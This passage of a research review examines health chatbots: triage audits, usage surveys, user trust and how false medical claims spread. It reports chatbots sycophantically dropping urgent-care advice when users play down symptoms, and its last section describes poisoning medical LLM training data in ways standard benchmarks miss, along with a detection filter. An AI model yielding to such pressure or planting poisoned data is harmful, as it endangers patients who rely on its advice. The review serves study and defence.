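In one case, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with data, the patient's oxygen is slightly low and the carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly high, which Ramaswamy and colleagues read as a sign that the breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 28 of 32 answers. Its usual explanation was that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using the neck muscles to breathe.

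The other patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is thirsty and slightly sick. The blood results show diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. In 5 of 32 answers, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. All 5 were in the version with data, and in at least one of them it correctly named the condition but still chose C.

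The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. One of the journal's reviewers objected that four vignettes were a small base for the main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Including these cases would have made the under-triage rate 17.2% (33 of 192), but they were run more than two weeks later, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The same reviewer also said that the 960 answers can't be treated as 960 independent tests if the variations barely affect the output.

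The figures of 51.6% and 17.2% both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. In this test, ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with textbook signs but did badly on an asthma attack that was dangerous because of how it was likely to progress.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design gave a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not for giving a verdict on a single message. OpenAI also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still working on the model's safety.

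Ramaswamy and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the artificial format. Because their vignettes were complete and well organised, they expected ChatGPT Health to do no better on the vaguer messages patients write. However, they had tried only one set of instructions, and they conceded, after a reviewer pressed them, that requiring the chatbot to answer with a letter may not capture the hedged advice it would otherwise give.

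Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, tested this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

They began with 17 cases of their own, which LLMs had drafted under a physician's direction. Five models answered each case under instructions like Mount Sinai's, and again as an ordinary patient's message with a free-text reply. Two LLMs acting as judges then converted the replies into letters. The models were right 63.6% of the time under the instructions and 70.1% of the time without them. The asthma case produced by far the largest effect. The researchers kept its wording fixed and asked each model 25 times for a letter and 25 times for free text. The table gives the number of answers that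 recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This seems to vindicate OpenAI. Three models always recommended emergency care in their own words, but seldom or never chose the lettered option for it. An early version of the paper, which reported only these results, attributed this to the format rather than to the models' capability.

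Then the team ran a more faithful replication, and the result went the other way. They took Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes, without the added remarks about relatives or obstacles to care, and gave them to six models. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, and the other four stayed. This time they varied two things separately. The case appeared either in Mount Sinai's wording or in a patient's own style, with the same facts, and the model answered either with a letter or in free text. That gives four formats:

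| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Mount Sinai's | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

When the models answered in free text, their overall accuracy barely changed, but they under-triaged the emergencies roughly twice as often, however the case was worded. In the format closest to a real patient's question, the under-triage rate was almost as high as the one reported in the headlines.

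Fraile Navarro and colleagues give several reasons for the reversal. The cases in their earlier study were different, and its diabetic patient was far sicker, with three days of missed insulin and vomiting. That study also removed some background instructions along with the letters, so nobody can tell which change helped. They put most weight on the scoring, because someone has to interpret a free-text answer to convert it into a letter, but a chosen letter needs no interpretation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study converted free text into letters too. There are too few cases to be confident, but a plausible explanation is that models write "go now" when a case looks clear-cut and a conditional plan when it doesn't, and that the scoring penalises conditional plans.

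### One patient, two scores

The case of the 23-year-old with diabetes, in the version without test results, shows how this happens. He writes that he has been very thirsty today, is passing a lot of urine and feels a bit sick, but that he isn't confused and can keep down sips of water. He asks whether he needs to be seen, and how soon.

When the prompt asked for a single letter, the six models chose the correct one, D, in all 12 answers.

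When the same message didn't ask for a letter answer, the models replied that this looked like ketoacidosis. They told him to check his glucose and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin) immediately, to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditional advice. That recommendation was to be seen that day, but Mount Sinai's scale has no option between C ("within 24–48 hours") and D ("now"). The judges often chose C, so those answers counted as under-triaging an emergency. One judge passed 3 of the 12 answers and the other passed 6.

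A man who followed this advice would go to hospital if his ketones were high or if he could not measure them. He would stay away only if the readings were reassuring, and he would still see someone that day. A physician on the team, who did not know the judges' scores, reviewed a sample of the answers. The physician rated two from the disputed emergency vignettes as safe and thought C was the appropriate letter for both.

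About 60% of all the free-text replies made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. The test stops after the first message, but in a real conversation the patient would reply and the advice would change.

Still, the lower scores are only partly an artefact, because advice in prose does seem to come across as less urgent. A frightened or exhausted patient may take in "get seen today" and miss the sentence about ketones. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compares letter answers with conversational replies on 527 clear cases, found the same pattern on a larger scale. All 12 models under-triaged more often and over-triaged less often in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rate rose from 7.1% to 25.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 8.5% to 17.8%. An LLM judge scored these replies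 too, but it agreed with human readers at least as often as they agreed with each other.

### What is left of the original finding

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate reflects how it was measured more than the models' ability. They are right about the rate itself. It ranges from 17% to 50% on the same four vignettes, depending on the format, so it cannot be used to estimate how dangerous chatbots are.

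But the format does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors, because other models did better in the same format. Given Mount Sinai's exact prompts, the six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in 12 of 12 answers, and did the same for the diabetic patient with test results. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 answers and the diabetic patient in 5 of 16. The comparison is loose, since the six models were tested under only one of the 16 conditions. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) also cites a better result on the same benchmark from OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, which under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies and none of those with objective data. ChatGPT Health therefore probably had a weakness in January 2026 that stronger systems lacked.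 According to Mount Sinai's log, it ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini, which may be part of the reason.

The asthma patient without test results is harder to judge. ChatGPT Health sent this patient to hospital in 1 of 16 answers. The six models did so in 4 of 12 answers with Mount Sinai's exact prompt and in none of 12 when they answered a patient's message in free text. GPT-5.2, which the team tested separately on Mount Sinai's prompts, did so in 16 of 16. Most of these systems may be making the same mistake, or D may not be the only defensible answer for someone who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The physician who reviewed the replies held the second view, but three physicians at Mount Sinai disagreed, relying on asthma guidelines. The case is weak evidence in either direction until more doctors have judged it.

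### When someone plays the symptoms down

Half of the Mount Sinai prompts included a remark from a relative or friend playing down the symptoms. In the borderline vignettes, where two letters were acceptable, the answer departed from its baseline 3.3% of the time without the remark and 13.3% of the time with it (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow (21 of 40). The remark seems mainly to have made the answers less consistent, rather than less urgent. In the vignettes with one correct letter, it had no significant effect on under-triage.

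The remark affects some other models more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 conditions of the two emergencies without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. For the diabetic patient, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 8 of 8 answers when the remark was left out and in 1 of 8 when it was included.

Patients often play down their symptoms, and may do so partway through a conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of triage chatbots with simulated users. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open model tuned for medicine. They correctly identified emergencies such as vaginal bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the user then played down the symptoms without adding any clinical information, they dropped the advice to seek urgent care and closed the conversation, which is a dangerous form of sycophancy.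 In a deployment in Kenya, the system initially maintained its advice to seek urgent care in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After the developers revised it, the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions maintained the advice in every scenario in which the user minimised the symptoms.

### Psychiatric emergencies and stated confidence

A chatbot usually has to judge the urgency of a psychiatric case from what the person writes, because there is rarely a blood result to go on. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes, divided equally among four levels of urgency. An LLM had rewritten each vignette as a long message from the patient or a relative, with every relevant fact included. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The rate was 8.1% for cases that at least three-quarters of clinician raters considered emergencies.

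The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended care that was too urgent. Accuracy was lowest, at 19.6%, for cases that needed an assessment within a week, although clinicians also agreed less about the intermediate levels. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most, as expected from the cut-off rule above. The chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Developers can probably move those lines more easily than they can teach a model to recognise danger.

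In the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbots often noticed that the person was deteriorating badly, but settled for care within 24–48 hours because some standard sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. ChatGPT Health had reasoned about the asthma patient in a similar way. Unlike in the dispute over Mount Sinai's test, the format made little difference here. When the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation instead of a letter, they still recognised 96.2% of the emergencies. (Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot, as employees or on contract.)

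The chatbots' stated confidence gave no useful warning of errors. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found much the same with ChatGPT Health, whose confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. The difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for the difficulty of the vignettes. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure therefore gives a patient little indication of whether its advice is right.

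Mount Sinai also checked whether a banner with a crisis line appeared when the user mentioned suicidal thoughts. It appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes. In one scenario it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably for people who had not identified a method of suicide than for those who had. That pattern rests largely on one scenario of each kind, so it may be due to chance. The evidence that the banner appears inconsistently is much stronger, and that is a serious problem in itself.

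### Whether chatbots ask before they advise

OpenAI's defence was that ChatGPT Health works by asking follow-up questions. *CARE-Bench*, by Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), tests whether models do that. Its 500 cases present the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response is either to ask for more information, to advise self-care or monitoring, to recommend a non-urgent visit, or to recommend urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies.

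When the right response was to ask for more details, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. Most often they recommended a non-urgent visit instead. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the rate of asking to 33.5%. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin, a family physician, had already argued from the Mount Sinai results that chatbots must get much better at asking for details that patients don't know are relevant.

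The models also differed widely in which errors they made. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the urgent cases, while Gemini Pro missed 37.3%. But GPT-5.5 recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet call for it, compared with 14.6% for Gemini Pro.

The 19.0% figure may understate how often models ask questions. The researchers capped the length of replies, which may have affected 14.3% of those written without the instruction, and chatbots tend to put their questions last. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit or lie down and sip water, listed more than a dozen signs that would justify calling an ambulance, and went through the common harmless causes. It ended by asking whether the room was spinning, whether the user had eaten, and whether they could walk steadily.

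## How many people ask chatbots about health, and how far they trust the answers

About a third of American adults asked a chatbot about their health in the past year, and most of those users say they trust such tools. This partly supports the second premise, that unreliable answers reach many people who trust them. But the figures usually cited for it are counts of people or messages, not of unreliable answers.

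### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Four hypothetical people use ChatGPT on the same evening. A retired teacher asks what cholesterol is, out of curiosity. A nursing student asks 40 questions before an exam. A man with a tight chest asks whether he can wait until morning, and the chatbot correctly tells him to call an ambulance. A woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot wrongly tells her it is safe.

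That makes four users, 43 questions, two decisions and one misleading answer. Researchers can count users through surveys, and companies can count the questions, but nobody has directly counted the decisions or the misleading answers, even though the claim of an "AI-driven infodemic" is about them.

### What the surveys found

The most informative survey is by KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, which polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March. In the past year, 32% had asked an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice. Some 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health, including some who asked about both. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%).

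Other surveys asked different questions and got different figures. In May, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults how often they use AI for health information. West Health and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* gives results from an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, and OpenAI included its own survey in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

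| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used AI for health in the past three months | 60% |
| Pew, October 2025 | Ever use chatbots for health information | 41% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Use AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| West Health–Gallup, late 2025 | Use AI for health information | 25% |
| Pew, October 2025 | Use chatbots for health often or extremely often | 7% |

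OpenAI's figure differs most from the others. The company's report presents it as a share of US adults, but Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey as one of ChatGPT users, who would naturally use AI more than other people. The two KFF figures are also hard to reconcile, since they would mean that nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about health in a given year does so every month. Rapid growth may explain part of this (monthly use was only 17% in June 2024), and the wording of the questions probably explains some of the rest.

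In the first KFF poll, 65% of users said wanting a quick answer was a major reason for asking a chatbot. Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable asking in private (36%), receiving test results before they could discuss them with anyone (28%), the cost of care (19%), and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18%). Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a regular provider or an appointment.

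The poll also comes closest to counting people who were facing a decision about their care. In the past year, 16% of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. That is more than half of those who asked about physical health. This figure doesn't show how often they did so or how often the chatbot was wrong.

### What OpenAI's 40 million counts

More than 40 million people worldwide message ChatGPT about healthcare each day, according to OpenAI's report. The figure covers users of ordinary ChatGPT, and "healthcare" includes comparing insurance plans and disputing bills. Outsiders cannot check the figure because it comes from the company's own anonymised message data.

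The Becker's Hospital Review article *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* presents a worldwide total of daily users as an American one. That would be about 15% of American adults every day, which is hard to believe when only 29% say they use any AI tool for health even once a month.

Other reports have wrongly applied the 40 million figure to ChatGPT Health, a separate product. Axios published the figure on 5 January 2026, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company at first gave access only to a small group of early users, with a waiting list for everyone else.

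ChatGPT Health let those users connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that answers could draw on their test results. OpenAI said that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It kept the conversations in a separate space, but the early users had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI began offering a revised version to adults in the United States, on free and paid plans, which can use connected records in any conversation if the user agrees (OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026)). The version that the Mount Sinai team tested in its first weeks therefore had few users, while the revised version is open to far more people but runs on newer models.

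OpenAI also reported in January that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 200 million people, asks about healthcare each week. The daily figure of 40 million people adds up to 280 million over seven days, so the average person who asks in a given week does so on 1.4 days, and most ask on only one.

In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "billions of messages a week" about health. Even two billion a week would be about 286 million a day, or seven for each of the 40 million people. Many must be follow-ups in the same conversation, so the number of separate questions lies between the number of people and the number of messages.

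### What people ask about

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, gives a better picture of the questions people ask. It analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, from January 2026, about 22% of them from the United States. An LLM wrote a short anonymous summary of each conversation and assigned the conversation to a category. Clinicians checked the method on a sample of conversations that people were allowed to read.

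| Purpose of the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic work | 11.6% |
| Symptoms, health worries and test results | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| A condition and its care | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and benefits | 2.7% |
| Digital tools and fitness apps | 0.4% |

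Symptoms and conditions together make up 18.9%, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues round to nearly one in five. About a third of the symptom conversations (32.7%) concerned new or unexpected symptoms, like those of the man with the tight chest. These conversations make up only 3.6% of all the health conversations.

The researchers reasonably consider one in five a lower bound for personal questions. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be a student or may have just taken the drug, and the classifier counts the question as general information in either case. The figure is also a share of conversations, not people, and the researchers could not see what users did afterwards.

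About one in seven of the conversations on symptoms and conditions were about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. A daughter describing her father's breathlessness over the phone may leave out what a doctor would notice at once, and audits of chatbots rarely include this source of error.

Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. OpenAI similarly reports that seven in ten ChatGPT health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If clinics open at those times on weekdays only, they are closed for 73% of the week, so conversations spread evenly across the week would produce a similar share.

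### AI summaries in search results

People can also get health advice from an LLM without choosing to. Google places AI Overviews, which are LLM-written summaries, above the links for many searches, and KFF points out that much of the public may be reading AI-generated health information this way. More than twice as many adults search for health information as ask a chatbot, so the summaries may well have the larger audience.

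In a Guardian investigation published in January 2026, health experts identified misleading advice in these summaries. According to Futurism's *Dangerous Advice*, one summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, although doctors recommend the opposite. Another gave wrong information about cancer tests for women, which could lead someone to dismiss real symptoms.

The summaries on liver blood tests contained a less obvious mistake. They gave normal ranges without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. A person with liver disease could compare their results with those ranges and wrongly conclude that they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for two of these searches, but the Guardian found that rewording the search could still bring one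 up.

Google disputed *The Guardian*'s findings, saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the summaries link to reputable sources and are broadly accurate, according to *Search Engine Journal*. The investigation can't settle whether the summaries are broadly accurate, because it gives bad examples without a total number of summaries to compare them with. It does establish that Google was showing some dangerous errors at the top of the page to people who had typed in a search.

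A search summary appears after a few typed words, whereas a chatbot can first ask for relevant details, such as someone's age when interpreting a liver test. Readers can check the summary through the links below it, but fewer people use them. A medical ethics post from BMJ cites a 40–60% drop in visits to the underlying websites and argues that one seemingly definitive answer is replacing the habit of browsing several sources.

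### How many misleading answers a day?

Anyone who wants a number for misleading answers has to build it from parts. One way is to take OpenAI's 40 million people a day, assume that one in five asks about personal symptoms or conditions, as in the Copilot study, and apply the 19.6% of answers that Tiller and colleagues rated highly problematic:

40,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.196 ≈ 1.6 million misleading answers a day

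The arithmetic is correct, but the three numbers describe different things. The 40 million are people, so the calculation assumes that each asks one question a day. It also leaves out all other chatbots and search summaries. It is probably out of date too, because OpenAI's figure for people who ask ChatGPT about health each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July. If daily use grew in proportion, the 40 million would now be about 52 million.

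The one-in-five figure comes from a different chatbot, whose users may ask about different things. It also depends on which questions are counted. The share would be 59.6% if every request for general information were really about the user's own health, and 3.56% if only new or unexpected symptoms counted.

The 19.6% figure is the least suitable of the three because the models were old, the prompts were leading, and few of the questions resembled a patient describing symptoms. Xiao and colleagues found lower rates for ChatGPT-5.5 on patients' questions, with 12.0% of answers not clinically acceptable and 3.3% containing major safety errors. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers that its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% over two months in spring 2026. However, it did not publish the share itself, so the fall could have been from 20% to 6% or from 1%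 to 0.3%.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption | Misleading answers a day |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1,570,000 |
| 52 million people a day | 2,040,000 |
| General questions also count as personal (59.6%) | 4,670,000 |
| 12.0% of answers are misleading | 960,000 |
| 3.3% of answers are misleading | 260,000 |
| Only new symptoms count (3.56%), and 3.3% of answers are misleading | 47,000 |

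The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest. The error rate gets nearly all the attention but accounts for only a sixfold difference. The rest comes from the share of questions assumed to matter, which varies by a factor of 17. Better audits of accuracy will therefore do little to narrow the range until someone finds out how many questions have answers that a decision depends on.

Even 47,000 misleading answers a day would add up to about 17 million a year, so they would reach many people under most plausible assumptions. But at an error rate of 3.3%, about 29 of every 30 answers would have no major safety error, and a person who receives a misleading answer still has to believe it before it can do much harm.

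### Whether readers can tell good answers from bad

Users tend to trust chatbots. In KFF's first 2026 poll, 69% of those who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't asked. People who distrust chatbots have little reason to consult one, so the gap doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it.

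People have also become more confident that they can judge what chatbots tell them. In 2024, 56% of adults told KFF that they were not confident they could tell whether information from a chatbot was true. By May 2026, 56% were confident they could, as were 69% of people who use AI for health every month.

An experiment from the MIT Media Lab gives some reason to doubt this confidence. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers selected 30 answers from each group and 30 by doctors, then showed each participant ten of these 90 at random.

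The researchers first asked 98 people to say whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The participants were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. Their average confidence was close to 4 on a five-point scale, whether they were right or wrong.

Another 96 people, who did not know where the answers came from, imagined that they were the patient and rated them:

| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
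|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' answers on any measure. People's willingness to follow the advice or seek further care did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

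In a final test, 100 people saw answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor. The label made no significant difference to their trust in the low-accuracy answers, even when it named an AI.

Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust AI answers too much, but their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" because most of the physicians had chosen "maybe", so the label did not necessarily mean that the answer was false. The doctors' answers were also a poor standard of comparison. One, on taping an American football player's fingers, is full of typing errors and hard to follow. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing who had written them, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3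 and the doctors, so it is hard to fault lay people for not seeing one.

The comparison between the two groups of AI answers is more reliable. The physicians had sorted these answers by accuracy, but readers called 87% of the less accurate ones valid and were nearly as willing to follow them as the more accurate ones. However, the participants were not ill, and each read single, short answers from a model that is now very old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but nothing in the experiment suggests that readers would be better at spotting those that remain.

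### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Part of the explanation is that chatbots write clearly. Participants in the second test found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers (4.58 for the high-accuracy group, 4.48 for the low-accuracy group and 3.97 for the doctors). Elsewhere on the internet, careless writing, such as a supplement advertisement full of spelling mistakes, gives readers some warning that the information may be unreliable. A chatbot's wrong answers are as well written as its right ones, so readers can't use the quality of the writing to tell them apart.

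A chatbot's tone can also mislead people. They reasonably pay attention when a doctor hesitates, because the hesitation usually reflects real doubt. The triage tests showed that a chatbot's confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is right.

Chatbots also tailor their answers to the person asking. An answer that mentions a woman's age, her tablets and last week's blood test resembles the advice of a doctor who has read her notes, even if the reasoning is poor. Products that connect to medical records will make such answers more common. They may also make the answers better, which would justify some of the extra trust people place in them.

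Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, worries that such persuasive, humanlike replies will falsely reassure people who cannot afford a doctor. In one scenario, a patient who is short of money asks what happens after a missed dose, learns that the immediate risk is low, and starts skipping doses. The answer might be accurate, and an audit of errors would then miss the problem. Barnhart presents this as a risk to anticipate, not as something researchers have observed.

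Finally, chatbots can supply references. A citation suggests that someone has checked the claim, and few patients are likely to look up the source themselves. This is a plausible explanation for their trust, but the MIT experiment can't confirm it because it did not compare answers with and without references. It also did not separate the effects of tone and personal detail.

### Do users check elsewhere?

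Many people are cautious about using chatbots for health information. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 59% of adults never used them for this purpose, and chatbots came last among seven sources. When Pew asked users about accuracy, 23% said the information was not too accurate or not at all accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. Users are mostly satisfied with chatbots, but not strongly. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis* reports that in a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 47% of those who use chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful. In KFF's first poll, 92% were satisfied with the answers on physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied.

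Most people who ask chatbots about health also see a doctor at some point. KFF found that 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In the West Health–Gallup survey, more than half of users said they turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor. These people use chatbots in addition to medical care, so a professional has a chance to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

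The remaining 42% of those who asked about physical health, or about 12% of all adults, did not follow up. Among those who asked about mental health, 58% did not. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked about physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older people. Some questions, such as what cholesterol is, don't require an appointment. Patients who do follow up may still not check the chatbot's answer, because they can see a doctor about the same complaint without mentioning it.

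Polls offer little data on how often people check chatbots' health answers. In May, KFF asked people who get health information from social media how they verify it. Only 36% said they check with a doctor most or every time, 35% said they consult another online source, and 21% said they look at a health agency's website. These percentages do not apply to chatbot users, although the poll's summary discusses these checking habits alongside users' confidence in both social media and AI.

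The kind of mistake can also affect whether a user sees a doctor. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man to go to hospital, he will see a doctor, who can correct the error. If it wrongly tells him that his symptoms can wait, he has less reason to see one. The 58% who follow up could therefore include most of the people a chatbot alarmed needlessly and few of those it falsely reassured. No poll so far has asked users what the chatbot advised before asking whether they followed up.

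## How false health claims spread through AI systems

The third premise is that false claims spread beyond a single conversation. This can happen even though normally only the user sees a chatbot's answer. The same mistake can appear in thousands of separate conversations, and it can get into web pages and journal articles, where other chatbots find it. There is good evidence that both can happen, but much less evidence on how often they do.

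### Contagion or a contaminated well

When one AI model repeats a mistake to many users, the mistake spreads from a common source, much as cholera can spread from a contaminated well. The users may have had no contact with one another. A viral post spreads more like measles, from person to person, as readers forward it.

The arithmetic is different too. If everyone who believes a rumour convinces R other people, the nth round of sharing adds Rⁿ new believers. With R = 2, the tenth round adds 1,024 people, and with R = 0.5 the rumour soon dies out. With a common source, R does not matter:

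people misled = N × e × b

Here N is the number of people who ask, e is the share of answers that contain the false claim, and b is the share of people receiving those answers who believe them. Suppose 100,000 people who take tablets for high blood pressure ask whether ibuprofen is safe for them. If 3% of the answers wrongly say yes, and 80% of the people who get them believe them, the chatbot has misled 2,400 people, even if none of them repeats the claim to anyone.

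The well is the better comparison for private advice because most users depend on models from the same few companies, they have no contact with each other, and a company that corrects its model protects all its users at once. The comparison also avoids Camargo and Simon's objection that people do not catch beliefs as they catch germs, since it does not involve contagion.

Unlike a well, which gives everyone the same water, a chatbot writes a new answer each time. If its mistakes were random, users would come away with different false beliefs, and no single claim would have spread. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the questions in their audit ten days later, the clinical content of the answers stayed consistent for 85% to 94% of them, which suggests that answers mostly repeat. But that figure covers right and wrong answers together, and the wrong ones may well be less stable.

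Person-to-person spread is still the better comparison for the machine-written posts and articles that De Angelis and colleagues had in mind, since people share these much as they share any other rumour. For private advice, the third premise has to be a weaker one, that the same false claims reach many people through separate conversations.

How many people a false claim reaches depends on how it gets into a chatbot's answers. A falsehood in the training data can affect anyone who uses the model. A false web page can affect anyone whose question leads a chatbot to retrieve it, and several companies' chatbots may retrieve the same page. A mistake in a hospital letter that a patient pastes into the chat affects only that patient.

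### False claims in the training data

Developers train models on far more text than doctors could check. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of this text impractical and prohibitively expensive. Most of the medical errors in it are accidental and come from old guidelines or confident forum posts. In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants false material where a model will learn from it.

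In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset. They added AI-written medical misinformation until it made up 0.001% of the training data. One extreme example, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

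*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses rose by 4.8% when the researchers tried to draw harmful text out of the poisoned models. Scores on the standard tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to suspect the poisoning. The researchers also built a filter that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful text, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

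In a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.001% would be ten million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of a thousand tokens each. Writing that much would once have taken a lot of work, but an LLM can now do it cheaply.

Such a small share of the dataset could have an effect because the probability a model gives to the next token depends mainly on text about the same subject. If the dataset has 200 pages about a rare operation and someone adds 200 false ones, half of what the model learns about that operation is false, regardless of the dataset's total size. The same number of false pages about paracetamol would make little difference. Poisoning should therefore work best on obscure subjects, which fewer people ask about.

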